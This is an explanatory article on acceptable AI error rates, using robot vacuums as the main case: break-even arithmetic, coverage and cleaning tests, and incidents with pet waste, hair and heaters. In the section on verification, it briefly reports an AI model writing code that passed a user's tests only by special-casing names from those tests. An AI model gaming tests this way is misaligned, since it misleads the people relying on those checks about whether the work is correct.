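# Robot vacuums and how much error is acceptable in AI when mistakes are cheap

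## How much error is acceptable: the basic reasoning

Every AI system makes mistakes, and how many are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A robot vacuum can miss a patch of floor every day and still be worth owning, but a driverless car that misses a pedestrian may kill someone. Both machines have to sense their surroundings and choose a path, yet a failure rate that hardly bothers a vacuum's owner would be intolerable in a car. Most attempts to decide how much error is acceptable start with how often a system fails and how much harm a failure does.

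Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, turned this into a rule of thumb. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he argued that in just about every successful deployment of AI, either a person in the loop checks, corrects or rescues the system while it works, or "the cost of failure, should the system blunder, is very low." He drew both conditions from iRobot's products. In 2002 the company launched the Roomba, a robot vacuum whose low price left little room for AI. This hardly mattered, because at worst the machine missed a patch of floor or a dustball. The same year, iRobot began sending robots to Afghanistan, and later to Iraq, to help soldiers disable improvised explosive devices. A failure there could kill someone, so a person always stayed in the loop.

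This is an experienced engineer's generalisation. Brooks did not count deployments or define "successful". He later blurred the line between his two conditions in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he wrote that most successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, "perhaps the person they are helping". He gave the Roomba as an example, since it has a handle and its owner picks it up and moves it when it gets into trouble. On that account the Roomba meets both conditions, and its failures do little harm partly because somebody is at home to fix them.

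Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer known for doubting current AI, took a similar view of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks to recognise patterns in data. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) describes it as at its best "where stakes are low and perfect results optional." His phone had found an old photograph of a rabbit that he had never labelled. The same software misses some rabbits and occasionally confuses baby photos of his two children, but he was not going to throw the phone away over those mistakes. He thought deep learning was not good enough for radiology and driverless cars, where a single error can kill someone.

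Marcus gave that verdict in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the language failures he listed came from GPT-3 and other systems that much stronger ones have since replaced. His point about stakes does not depend on those examples, and he still held it three years later. He told the news agency AFP, in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), that generative AI would be useful where occasional errors don't matter much, and he named coding and brainstorming as examples. Coding is a debatable example, since bugs range from harmless to ruinous.

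### Error rate, severity and expected loss

A system's error rate is the share of tasks, decisions or hours of use in which it fails. Severity is how much harm one failure does. The expected loss is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, added up over all kinds of failure.

A machine that fails once in ten tasks and does $2 of harm each time has an expected loss of 20 cents a task. One that fails once in a million tasks and does $5 million of harm each time has an expected loss of $5 a task, 25 times as much, even though its owner may never see it fail.

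Expected loss is one of the standard technical meanings of "risk". *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists it with others, such as the probability alone of an unwanted event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysts commonly measure the severity of an accident by the number of people killed. The European Union's AI Act defines risk more loosely as "the combination" of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), which does not require multiplying the two.

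A setting is "low stakes" when one mistake, or even a few, does little harm. Email spam filters and product suggestions are ordinary examples, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists both among the uses that present no particular risk. A use is "safety-critical" when a failure can kill or seriously injure people. Many uses are neither, such as deciding benefits claims, where a wrong decision causes no physical injury but can still ruin a year of someone's life.

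### The break-even rule

Suppose a person and a machine can both do a job. The job is worth v when done well, and an error causes a loss L in addition to the loss of v. The machine fails at rate p and the person at rate q. Each job costs c_m with the machine and c_h with the person.

The machine delivers v in the share of tasks that go well, causes L in the share that go badly, and costs c_m every time. Its average net value per task is therefore

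(1 − p)v − pL − c_m, which simplifies to v − p(v + L) − c_m.

The same steps give v − q(v + L) − c_h for the person. The sum v + L appears because an error costs the owner twice: the good result never arrives, and the damage does. Setting the two expressions against each other, v cancels, and the machine is the better choice when

(p − q)(v + L) ≤ c_h − c_m.

On the left is the extra expected loss from the machine's worse work. On the right is the money it saves. Dividing through by v + L gives the excess error that an owner can tolerate:

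p − q ≤ (c_h − c_m) / (v + L).

Some invented figures show how steeply this falls. A person charges $10 for a job and the machine does it for 50 cents, a saving of $9.50. The job is worth $11 when it goes well, and a botched one causes $1 of trouble, so v + L is $12. Then 9.50 / 12 is about 0.79, and the machine could fail 79 more times in every 100 tasks than the person does before the owner would be better off paying the person. Real owners would lose patience well before that, which only means that their annoyance belongs in L. Now hold the saving at $9.50 and raise the stakes:

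| Value plus loss at stake (v + L) | Extra errors at break-even, for a saving of $9.50 |
|---|---|
| $12 | 79 in 100 |
| $100 | 95 in 1,000 |
| $1,000 | about 1 in 105 |
| $10,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| $1 million | about 1 in 105,000 |

Ten times the stakes means a tenth of the tolerance, all the way down.

The rule compares the machine with a person and doesn't require perfection. If the two cost the same, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes p ≤ q, so the machine must at least match the human benchmark, which is people's measured performance on the same task under the same conditions. If people are bad at the task, this standard is low. People who think AI is held to too strict a standard usually cite q, while those who think the standard is too lax cite L.

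A machine that costs more than the person it replaces has to make fewer errors to be worth using. Suppose it costs $5 more per task. If each error costs $12, the machine would need to make 42 fewer errors in every 100 tasks, which is impossible if the person makes only two. If each error costs $1 million, it needs to make only one fewer in every 200,000 tasks. So an expensive, very accurate machine can be worth using in jobs where errors cost too much to use a cheap, inaccurate one.

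Even when mistakes do little harm, a machine has to save enough effort to make up for them. If it saves almost none, it can make very few errors before it stops being worth using. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Where AI Provides Value*, give the example of software that suggests replies to short text messages. A bad suggestion does almost no harm, but typing the message was quick anyway, and people find the feature annoying.

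The closest published forerunner of this arithmetic is *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which proposed using expected value to choose whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. Its criterion separates misses (a real fault goes unnoticed) from false alarms (a warning with no fault behind it), and uses the prior probability of a fault and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

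Counting misses and false alarms separately can reverse the choice between a person and a machine. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one case in 1,000 has a fault, a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $50. A person misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms in 1% of sound cases. A machine misses 5% of faults and raises false alarms in 4% of sound cases. The machine has the lower expected loss, about $7.00 a case against $10.50, because it misses half as many faults and misses account for most of the loss. The person would still score higher on overall accuracy, because the machine is wrong about four times as often.

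### Jobs that nobody would otherwise do

Often there is no person to compare the machine with, because nobody would pay for one. The alternative is that the job stays undone, which is worth zero. The machine then only has to come out ahead of nothing:

p(v + L) + c_m ≤ v.

For the $11 job above, a 50-cent machine passes this test if it fails at no more than 87 out of 100 tasks. It can be far worse than any human worker and still leave its owner better off, because the owner wasn't going to hire anyone to do the job.

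Schneier and Sanders describe several uses of this kind. They write that AI "will often not be as effective as a human doing the same job", but that people may still use it for its speed, scale, scope (the number of different things one system can do) or sophistication (the number of factors it can weigh at once). A skilled human can restore a blurred image well, but too slowly to work through large collections of images or video. A human marketer can judge which advertisement suits a certain kind of customer, but no firm could hire enough marketers to do this for every visitor to every website. As an example of failure, they cite customer service chatbots, which companies install because the software scales but which often get in the way of customers who need help. In terms of the rule, these companies counted their saving in c_m but left the customer's wasted time out of L.

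When errors are expensive, the standard stays nearly as strict even if no human is available to do the job. If v + L rises to $1 million while the job is still worth $11, the machine can fail about once in 95,000 tasks before it becomes better to leave the job undone.

Working out c_m takes care because the person in the loop may be out of sight. Brooks describes shops without checkouts where customers could pick up goods and walk out, and an automatic system would charge their cards. He says remote staff in India spent an hour or more on each customer, watching and rewatching video to see what had gone into the basket. A buyer who priced that system as pure software would have greatly overestimated the saving. The online retailer behind the shops has since closed them.

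### Sorting real cases by performance and severity

A team deciding whether to build something rarely knows p, q or L. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs only rough judgements, and built it from 774 real cases. They began with 478 incidents of harm, taken from two public databases of AI incidents and from earlier academic surveys, and merged similar ones to reach 261. They then added 64 widely used applications, such as voice assistants and fraud detection, and 449 industry case studies that the company Evidently AI had collected. They left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they wanted systems that did harm when used as intended.

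Five researchers rated every case by how much expertise the task takes and how well the AI must perform to be useful. They then wrote possible causes of failure on sticky notes and sorted the notes into themes over a year of weekly meetings. This produced seven three-by-three grids. The most relevant one here, the Cost of Errors matrix, plots expected model performance against severity of error. Better performance means fewer errors, so the grid roughly shows how often errors happen and how much harm they do.

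Saxena and colleagues conclude that errors may be acceptable if they are frequent but mild, or severe but rare, and that a system with frequent and severe errors is harmful. When a music service picks an unwanted song, the listener can skip it with one tap. A high-speed crash in autonomous driving is far more severe. A project with frequent and severe errors can make them rarer or limit the damage they do. Warehouse operators made robot errors rarer by laying out floors for the robots and keeping pedestrians away during working hours. Investment banks spent heavily to limit the damage from automated trading errors.

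The most persuasive part of the paper is a set of paired cases that use similar technology but fall in different places on the grid. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A false positive can lead to the unjust separation of a family, and a false negative can leave a child in lethal danger. The county later used a similar model, Hello Baby, to decide which parents of newborns should hear about voluntary support services. With this model, a false positive means an unneeded offer, which the family can decline, and a false negative means a missed offer, which a basic tier of services open to everyone partly makes up for. Both models predict foster care placement from the same patchy administrative records. A moderately accurate model became good enough because the county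 changed what it did with the predictions.

The paper also includes a test that resembles the term p − q, which is whether the system consistently or frequently adds to the existing risk. Drivers have occasionally had accidents while following faulty satellite navigation, including one who drove off a collapsed bridge, but the researchers consider such cases too rare to outweigh the tool's value.

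The sample behind the grid cannot show how common any kind of failure is, because it combines incidents that made the news with case studies that companies were happy to publish. The researchers settled disagreements over labels by discussion and knew how each paired case had turned out before they placed it. Placement also takes judgement, and the researchers themselves describe the errors of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser, as prevalent in one passage and rare in another. They present the method as descriptive and preliminary, and they do not claim to weigh benefits fully. Even with a better sample, the grid's three columns could not separate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 105,000. Both would count as excellent performance, but with a million dollars at stake only the lower rate is anywhere near good enough.

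### What a single error rate hides

The break-even rule treats all errors alike, but most machines fail in several ways, and a rare failure can account for most of the expected loss. If a machine does $1 of harm in 30% of tasks and $5,000 of harm in one task out of 10,000, the common failure has an expected loss of 30 cents per task and the rare one 50 cents. A customer who tries the machine for a month will learn a lot about the common failure but almost certainly nothing about the rare one. A better estimate multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by its loss and adds the results, though the total will be too low if someone has overlooked a kind of failure.

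Detectability, meaning how soon and how easily someone notices a mistake, also affects how much error is acceptable. Suppose a machine fails one time in ten, a check catches 90% of its errors, and each repair costs $10. If an uncaught error costs $1,000, the check is worth up to about $89 per task. If an uncaught error costs $12, the check is worth only 18 cents, so it makes sense to skip it. This fits Saxena and colleagues' observation that smartwatch users expect step counters to miscount and don't need to find the errors.

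Checking takes the most effort when wrong answers look right. This point is central to *Against Vibes*, in which the computer scientist William Bowman (2026) argues that the usefulness of a generative model, the kind of AI that produces text or code on request, depends on three things: how much effort asking takes compared with doing the work directly, how much effort it takes to verify the result, and whether the process matters for its own sake, as it does for a student learning to program. He once asked a model to install software whose name he had forgotten, and it gave him a one-line command that he could recognise as correct at a glance. Another time, he spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, for a program that he could have written himself in 300 to 400 lines. The code passed his tests but was useless because its logic treated particular names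 from the tests as special cases.

These anecdotes come from one programmer, but the mechanism is general. A compiler catches a missing bracket automatically, while an error that looks like correct work takes an expert's time to find. Bowman predicts that better models could increase that time, because users will trust them more and the remaining errors will be subtler. ChatGPT can draft a legal motion in moments, but a lawyer must then verify every citation in case it is made up, and Saxena and colleagues judge that the checking cancels the gain. The combined cost of the machine and the check is then back up to c_h, which leaves no tolerance for error.

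Reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, and at what cost. For a reversible mistake, L is roughly that cost. An average loss is harder to apply to an irreversible mistake such as a death, because averages hold over many repetitions and a person can die only once. When errors are cheap and reversible, the owner can start using the machine and count its errors. When errors are expensive, somebody has to set an acceptance threshold, which is a failure rate or accuracy that the system must be shown to reach before anyone may use it. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 105,000 tasks takes about 315,000 consecutive tasks without a failure.

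Errors can also cluster. A systematic error recurs in the same circumstances, so repeating the task does not remove it. A photo app that overlooks a cluttered picture of a rabbit today will probably do so again tomorrow. Correlated errors occur when many copies of a system fail at once from a shared cause. Suppose 1,000 machines each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, a repair service gets about one call a day. If they all share one fault, it gets no calls for nearly three years and then 1,000 in a morning. If each failure does the same harm, the expected loss is the same in both cases, but hospitals, repair crews and insurers would find the second far harder to cope with. Schneier and Sanders count scale as an advantage of AI, but using one system in millions of places also makes correlated errors more likely than they are among human workers, who tend to make their mistakes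 separately.

The rule also adds gains and losses together regardless of who gets them. Fraud Detect, software that American public agencies have used to flag suspect benefit claims, saves the agency staff time, while the claimant bears the cost of a wrong refusal. Saxena and colleagues report that it left about 600,000 people in California without essential services. Suppose such a system saves an agency $9.50 a claim, and a wrongful refusal costs the agency $12 in paperwork and the claimant $3,000. An agency that counts only its own costs will accept up to 79 extra errors per 100 claims. If it also counts the claimant's loss, it will accept only about one in 317. Even at that rate, the claimants who lose $3,000 get no share of the $9.50, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk.

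## The first Roomba: useful while cleaning worse than a person

The Roomba went on sale in September 2002 for $199, and it cleaned less deeply than an ordinary vacuum cleaner. iRobot could have built something more capable at a higher price. Garfinkel (2002) recounted in *iRobot Roomba* that when people asked the company's chief executive, Colin Angle, for a robot to clean their floors, he told them they could have one tomorrow for $10,000. Few were interested. Helen Greiner, a co-founder, told MIT Technology Review (2006) that iRobot knew how to add a remote control, a charging station and scheduling to the first model but left them out to keep the price down.

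In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020), one of the Roomba's inventors, describes a proposal he wrote with his colleague Paul Sandin in 1999. In response, iRobot's management gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype, which carried a brush around the floor and mostly didn't get stuck.

### A carpet sweeper with three watts of suction

An ordinary vacuum draws about 1,400 watts, which would drain the battery of a Roomba-sized robot in about a minute. A bigger battery would have raised the price and made the robot too large to fit under furniture. Jones and Sandin turned instead to the carpet sweeper, which Melville Bissell patented in 1876. It uses a turning brush to knock dirt into a bin, and it needs so little power that a person can push it easily.

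The engineers knew that a sweeper would clean more slowly and less deeply than a powerful vacuum. They expected long running times to make up for the slowness, and daily use to make up for the lack of depth by picking up dirt before it could work its way into the carpet.

A few months before the launch, Roomba's developers watched from behind a one-way mirror as a focus group tried a prototype. People liked it, and it picked up the test dirt well. When the facilitator mentioned that it had a sweeper and no vacuum, the group halved the price they were willing to pay, even though the robot cleaned as well as before. Jones blames decades of advertising that taught people to judge a cleaner by the power it draws.

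The project manager ruled that the Roomba must have a vacuum, "even if it does nothing." The battery could spare about three watts for it. Jones built a test version from the insides of an old heat gun, cardboard and packing tape, and found that air moved through a very narrow inlet as fast as in an ordinary vacuum, though in much smaller volume. The vacuum did help with the cleaning. Jones doesn't report how many people were in the focus group or what prices they named, so the story is weak evidence about buyers in general. It does show that people can value a product less because of a weakness they haven't seen affect its work.

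The engineers had worried from the start that customers would expect too much. They called the robot DustPuppy because a puppy tries hard to please and sometimes messes up, and they hoped the name would make customers patient with it. iRobot hired a naming firm, and after many consumer tests DustPuppy became Roomba. The worry was reasonable, according to what Brooks later made the first of his three laws of AI, which is that people who see a system do one task immediately guess how good it is at related ones, and usually guess far too high. Jones noticed that people who watched the Roomba did this too, crediting it with intricate plans.

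### Cruise, Escape and the arbiter

The first Roomba did not plan a route because it could not determine its position. A person vacuums in rows, and people advised the engineers to program the robot to remember where it had been, but software alone can't do that. Without a sensor to measure position, small errors in distance and direction build up, as they do for someone walking in a circle with their eyes closed. Around 2000, position sensing would have added more than $1,000 to the cost of a $199 product.

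Jones describes a controller that needs at least two behaviours, each a small program that can send commands to the motors:

- Cruise ignores every sensor and constantly commands the motors to drive forward.
- Escape monitors two switches behind the front bumper. If the left switch closes, Escape commands a spin to the right, and if the right one closes, a spin to the left. If both close at once, it picks a direction arbitrarily. If neither is closed, it sends nothing.

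When the robot hits a chair leg, the Cruise and Escape behaviours send conflicting commands. A piece of code called the arbiter passes on the command with the highest priority, in this case Escape's. So the robot stops, turns on the spot until the bumper is free and drives off in a new direction. The finished product had more behaviours, but they followed the same principle.

The Roomba's shape makes Escape reliable. The body is round and the drive wheels sit on its diameter, so the robot can always turn in place without hitting anything. A square robot that drove into a tight gap might have no room to turn.

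### Why random motion is enough

A path made of straight runs and arbitrary turns sounds wasteful, but its cost is easy to estimate. Divide the floor into N small patches, each as large as the area the brush covers in an instant, and assume that the brush is equally likely to be over any of them. The chance that it misses a given patch in one instant is 1 − 1/N. By the time the robot has swept an area n times the floor's, nN instants have passed, and the chance that it has missed the patch every time is

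(1 − 1/N)^(nN) ≈ e^(−n),

where e is about 2.718. This is also the share of the floor that it misses on average. The last column below gives the running time in an imaginary 15-square-metre room for a robot that sweeps three square metres a minute.

| Area swept, as a multiple of the floor's (n) | Share of floor missed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 14% | 10 minutes |
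| 3 | 5% | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 2% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 0.7% | 25 minutes |

A robot that followed perfect rows would finish in five minutes. One that moves randomly takes three times as long to reach 95% of the floor, but this hardly matters to an owner who is doing something else. It would make no sense to pay a person by the hour to clean this way.

The missed 5% also changes from day to day. If each day's misses are independent, the robot has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of missing a given patch two days in a row. Over a year of daily cleaning, it would miss any one patch on about 18 days, and would miss it two days in a row about once.

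Frequent cleaning makes up for weak cleaning in a similar way. Let one unit of dirt fall each day, and let each cleaning remove a share r of whatever is there, once every T days. The floor settles into a cycle in which the dirt left just after a cleaning, x, equals (1 − r)(x + T), so x = T(1 − r)/r. Dirt then builds up evenly until the next cleaning, which adds T/2 on average. The average amount of dirt on the floor is therefore

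T(1/r − 1/2).

If a floor gains one unit of dirt a day, a person who vacuums weekly and removes 90% of the dirt each time leaves an average of 4.3 units on the floor. A robot that runs daily and removes only 40% leaves an average of 2.0, so the floor is usually cleaner even though each cleaning is much worse. The robot would match the weekly vacuuming by removing only about 21% of the dirt each day.

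### What repetition never removes

These results assume that the robot is equally likely to reach every patch and that its brush can lift every kind of dirt. Neither is true in a real home. The round body, which can always turn free, can't fit into a corner, for example. A disc 33 centimetres across, pushed as far as it will go into a right-angled corner, stops almost 7 centimetres short of the point and leaves the same 58 square centimetres or so uncovered every day. The brush sits inside the disc, so it misses more than that unless a side brush sweeps some of the dirt out.

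Missing the stairs is another systematic error, and so is missing the floor under a low sofa. Sayers, in *Best robot vacuum cleaners 2026*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, lists robots between 8 and 11 centimetres tall. The shortest can fit under a sofa with a 9-centimetre gap, but the tallest will miss that floor every time it cleans.

If a share s of the floor is out of reach, the part that the robot has never cleaned after d days is

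s + (1 − s)e^(−nd).

With s at 4% and n at 3, that comes to 8.8% after one day and 4.2% after two, and then it stays at 4%. An owner who wants those patches clean has to do them by hand, because a longer run or a second robot of the same design would miss them too.

Some places fall between these extremes. For example, the robot can fit between the legs of a dining table but rarely approaches at the right angle. If it visits that area at a fifth of the average rate and n is 3, it misses a given patch there on 55% of days. The chance that it misses the patch every day for a week is only 1.5%, so daily runs still clean the area, but more slowly.

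A robot can also repeat a mistake within a single run. In *Robot vacuum cleaners to avoid buying*, from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, lab testers watched a Eureka E20 Plus get stuck in a rug's tassels, free itself and roll straight back into them.

Dirt deep in a carpet builds up, as it does in a corner the robot can't reach. Suppose a tenth of each day's dirt sinks too deep for the robot's brush. The robot that removes 40% of the loose dirt each day still keeps that dirt low, but after three weeks there is more buried dirt than loose dirt, and it keeps growing. This is one reason people still use an ordinary vacuum every week or month.

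### The owner's share of the work

The early robots often got stuck or ran over things, so owners had to either clear every room first or stand ready to rescue them, according to *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, from the product-testing company RTINGS. If one got stuck while its owner was at work, the job stayed unfinished. The owner is the person in the loop Brooks had in mind when he pointed to the Roomba's handle. Relying on the owner suits a vacuum because a stuck robot is easy to notice and can wait for hours. *2 Best Robot Vacuums of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, still counts a carrying handle towards a robot's ease-of-use score and advises buyers to pick up clothes, toys and other objects before each run.

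*9 Reasons Robot Vacuums Just Aren't Worth The Cost*, from the technology site BGR, argues against the machines partly because of the work they create. It says that the brushes need cleaning at least once a week, which can take ten to fifteen minutes, and that tidying up and looking for a stuck robot take as long as vacuuming by hand. People also have to tidy before ordinary vacuuming, as the article concedes, but a robot that runs every day needs a clear floor every day.

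Whether a robot saves time depends on the home, as some rough arithmetic shows. Someone who vacuums by hand for 20 minutes twice a week spends 40 minutes. In a tidy flat, a daily robot might need one minute of clearing before each run, 12 minutes of brush cleaning a week and one three-minute rescue, or 22 minutes in all. In a cluttered family house, with five minutes of clearing a day and four rescues a week, the total is 59 minutes, more than vacuuming by hand. If the owner of the tidy flat still vacuums by hand once a fortnight, the weekly saving shrinks from 18 minutes to eight. Only the brush-cleaning time comes from BGR, and the other figures are guesses. Under the break-even rule, all these minutes count against the robot.

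Which? has argued both sides of whether robot vacuums are too fiddly. *7 robot vacuum cleaner myths examined and explained* calls the complaint "mostly false", since an app will usually alert the owner when the machine gets stuck. Sayers warns that in homes with thick carpets, clutter or a complicated layout, looking after the robot can quickly take more time than it saves. She finds the machines most useful in uncluttered homes with hard floors, where they can run daily.

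### How well current robots clean

The standard IEC/ASTM 62885-7 gives engineers a common way to measure these robots. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *EN IEC/ASTM 62885-7:2021* (2021), it covers dust, debris and fibre pick-up in a straight line, as well as the gaps and thresholds a robot can pass. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) states that the standard sets no performance or safety requirements, so a manufacturer can follow its methods exactly and still sell a robot that cleans poorly.

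The technology site CNET overhauled its robot vacuum tests in late 2025, using a room built to IEC standards. Its engineers scatter sand on hardwood and carpet panels, weigh each panel before and after a pass, and average five runs per surface. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* reports the results for CNET's first 24 robots and some later ones. Most of the top picks removed over 80% of the sand from hardwood, and a Roomba 205 removed 99.27%. On mid-pile carpet, the best robot removed 47.54% and a Eureka J15 Pro Ultra removed 1.74%. CNET described the best carpet result as 86% better than the runner-up's, which puts the second-best robot at about 26%.

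The best carpet robot easily exceeds the 21% a day that matches a thorough weekly vacuuming, the runner-up barely exceeds it, and the Eureka falls far short. The comparison makes the robots look better than they are, because sand scattered just before a test has had no time to sink in.

The closest comparison of robots with uprights and other ordinary vacuums comes from older Which? tests of fine dust on carpet. The worst ordinary vacuums picked up 10% of the dust and the best 95%, according to Which?'s *How we test vacuum cleaners*. The worst robots picked up 4% of the dust ground into a carpet and the best picked up half, according to Which?'s *Ecovacs Deebot T9*. The conditions may not have been identical, and Which? replaced the dust in its robot tests with crushed cereal in 2026. Still, a good robot would seem to pick up more dust than a bad upright but less than a good one.

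In newer tests, robots clean carpets less well than standard vacuums. Sayers, whose team tested most of its robots in May 2026, writes that even the best can't match a standard vacuum's cleaning power on carpet, and that only a handful did a decent job of picking up food debris. Consumer Reports finds that uprights and canisters are better at deep-cleaning both carpet and hardwood, and recommends robots for regular touch-ups. CHOICE reaches a similar conclusion from its own lab tests. One of the low-scoring models it advises against, the Eureka E20 Plus, costs 1,071 Australian dollars and scored 95% on hard floors but 18% on carpet.

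People who sell robots sometimes object to the models chosen for tests. The Swiss consumer programme *Kassensturz* compared eight robots and concluded that they don't replace ordinary cleaning appliances. In *This robot vacuum cleaner test’s embarrassing, «Kassensturz»!*, Keller (2025) complained that almost all of them were basic models. Keller was writing for Galaxus, an online shop that sells robot vacuums. Which? and CNET tested expensive models too, so the choice of models can't explain their results.

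European regulators have avoided deciding how well a robot vacuum must clean. The European Commission's 2013 ecodesign regulation for vacuum cleaners exempted robots because of their "particular characteristics". The European consumer federation BEUC (2019) wanted them included, but acknowledged that some requirements written for mains-powered machines would be too easy for robots. An undated proposal published by the Swedish Energy Agency would require mains-powered household vacuums to pick up at least 75% of the dust from carpet. A robot that removes 40% would fail that threshold, but if it ran every day, it might keep a floor cleaner than a vacuum that passes but is used less often.

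### What mapping robots still get wrong

Many current robots have the position sensing that Jones couldn't afford. They map the home with cameras or lidar, which measures distance by laser, and then clean in planned rows. Engadget's *What are the downsides of robot vacuums?* notes that the cheapest models still turn away only after bumping into something, and can go over the same patch repeatedly at a barrier.

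A map saves time but doesn't guarantee full coverage. The highest coverage in CNET's lab at the end of 2025 was 83.8% of the test room, according to its guide *Best Robot Vacuums*. By the formula above, a random path would reach that share of an empty room after sweeping 1.8 times the room's area. The figure doesn't show whether the robot missed the same 16% each time, which matters more to an owner than the percentage. A random robot eventually gets to most places it can reach, but a mapping robot whose map wrongly marks a patch as blocked will skip it on every run until somebody corrects the map.

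Maps also go out of date. After moving furniture, BGR's reviewers heard the message "positioning failed", and the robot had to map the room again. Mirrors can confuse lidar, so Jakab (2025), in *Test Bench 1.0*, added a full-length mirror to RTINGS's robot test room.

Small objects on the floor remain a problem even for robots that can recognise some of them. CNET placed six in each robot's path: a cord, a pet toy, a sock and three pieces of imitation pet waste. Techwalla reports that seven of the 24 robots avoided none of them, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance". RTINGS runs its obstacle test three times because the same robot often behaves differently from one run to the next, so an owner can't learn much from one successful run past a phone cable. Jakab's scoring includes the number of times a tester had to free the robot.

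The robots that cleaned best in CNET's lab tended to be poor at avoiding objects. Only nine of the 24 both avoided at least three of the six objects and picked up at least 40% of the debris. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher whom CNET consulted, explained that strong cleaning requires speed and close contact with the floor, while avoidance requires slower movement and frequent sensor checks. The trade-off isn't absolute, since a $600 Yeedi M14 Plus avoided five objects and picked up half the debris. For most buyers, the choice is between more grit left in the carpet and more trips to untangle the robot, although running over some objects has worse consequences.

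No robot vacuum on sale can handle stairs yet, according to Engadget. BGR describes a prototype, the Roborock Saros Rover, that climbs stairs on wheeled legs and makes some attempt to vacuum them on the way, but it doesn't appear to be able to come back down.

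## When a robot vacuum's mistakes are costly

Dog owners have found that a Roomba can do worse than miss a patch of floor or a dustball, which Brooks thought was the worst it could do. If a robot runs over fresh dog feces, its wheels and brush pick them up and spread them along its wandering path, which covers nearly the whole floor. Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas*, a review mostly about privacy, mentions the videos of robots doing this.

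Robot vacuums have also caught a sleeping woman's hair, pushed heaters into flammable things, and let strangers see inside homes. In some of these cases, the robot misread what was in front of it. In others, the fault was elsewhere in the product, such as in the battery, the company's servers or the handling of the robot's pictures. Better AI won't fix a problem that would have happened even if the robot had recognised every object perfectly.

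### Pet waste

A robot vacuum with dog mess on its brush does more damage every minute it runs, unlike one that is stuck, and nobody is there to stop it if the owner has set it to run while the house is empty. Early models couldn't distinguish a mess from the floor, so they drove over it.

Users had complained for years about robot vacuums running over pet waste by September 2021, when iRobot announced a fix, according to LBC's *iRobot guarantees new autonomous robotic vacuum cleaner will avoid pet accidents* (2021). SlashGear reported that the new Roomba j7+ had a front camera aimed at the floor and more onboard processing power for recognising objects. iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste. Other makers claimed their robots could also avoid it, but Colin Angle said iRobot was the first to back the claim with a replacement, according to Popular Science's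 *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*.

The promise covers much less than the full damage. iRobot's *What is P.O.O.P?* (Pet Owner Official Promise) limits it to one year and to the robot, so the owner still pays for the carpet. A later version, *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, extends it to every model with a front camera but still covers only solid cat or dog waste, not the soft waste that spreads furthest.

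A guarantee also doesn't show how often the camera fails. Suppose one robot in 200 hits a mess in its first year and a replacement costs iRobot $400. The guarantee would then cost $2 per robot sold, which is cheap advertising. In CNET's later lab tests, some robots still ran into every piece of imitation pet waste.

Recognition makes accidents rarer, but manufacturers can also limit the damage when one happens. The Chinese drone maker DJI designed its first robot vacuum, the Romo, to drive more slowly and slow its side brushes in areas with pets so that it spreads less dirt, according to a launch announcement from PIABO, a public relations agency.

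### Hair, heaters and batteries

In January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, woke in pain on her floor because a robot vacuum had sucked in her hair. She couldn't free herself and called the fire department. Two paramedics got her hair out, and she lost several strands but escaped serious injury, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* carried a photograph of the rescue from the local fire service, which gives the story better support than most of its kind. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, identified the machine as a Roomba, then added a correction from iRobot saying it wasn't one of its models.

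The robot did not steer around the head because it could not recognise one. This failure was foreseeable, because many people in South Korea sit and sleep on the floor.

People can trip over a robot too. *Floor Cleaners as Helper Pets*, a study of a prototype vacuum made to look like a cat, lists this as a risk for people with late-stage dementia in two Danish care homes, though it reports no accident. A stumble that wouldn't hurt a young adult can break an older person's hip, so the severity of the same mistake depends on who lives with the robot.

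The other objects in the room matter as much. A bumper robot finds its way around by gently pushing against things like chair legs, and the same push can move a heater. The Tokyo Fire Department's *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* (2019), a warning about using robot vacuums near electric heaters, describes two fires that began after a robot pushed a heater against something flammable. A robot can also turn a heater in a new direction or drag it by the cord. The department told people to unplug their heaters before letting a robot run by itself.

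Battery fires are unrelated to how a robot steers. METI's *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について* (2024), a list of serious product accidents from Japan's industry ministry, includes one involving a self-propelled vacuum already under recall. The ministry suspected that the product caused the accident. NITE (2025), the Japanese agency that investigates such accidents, recorded a fire in Gifu that broke out near a charging robot vacuum and burned its surroundings. Investigators had not yet established the cause.

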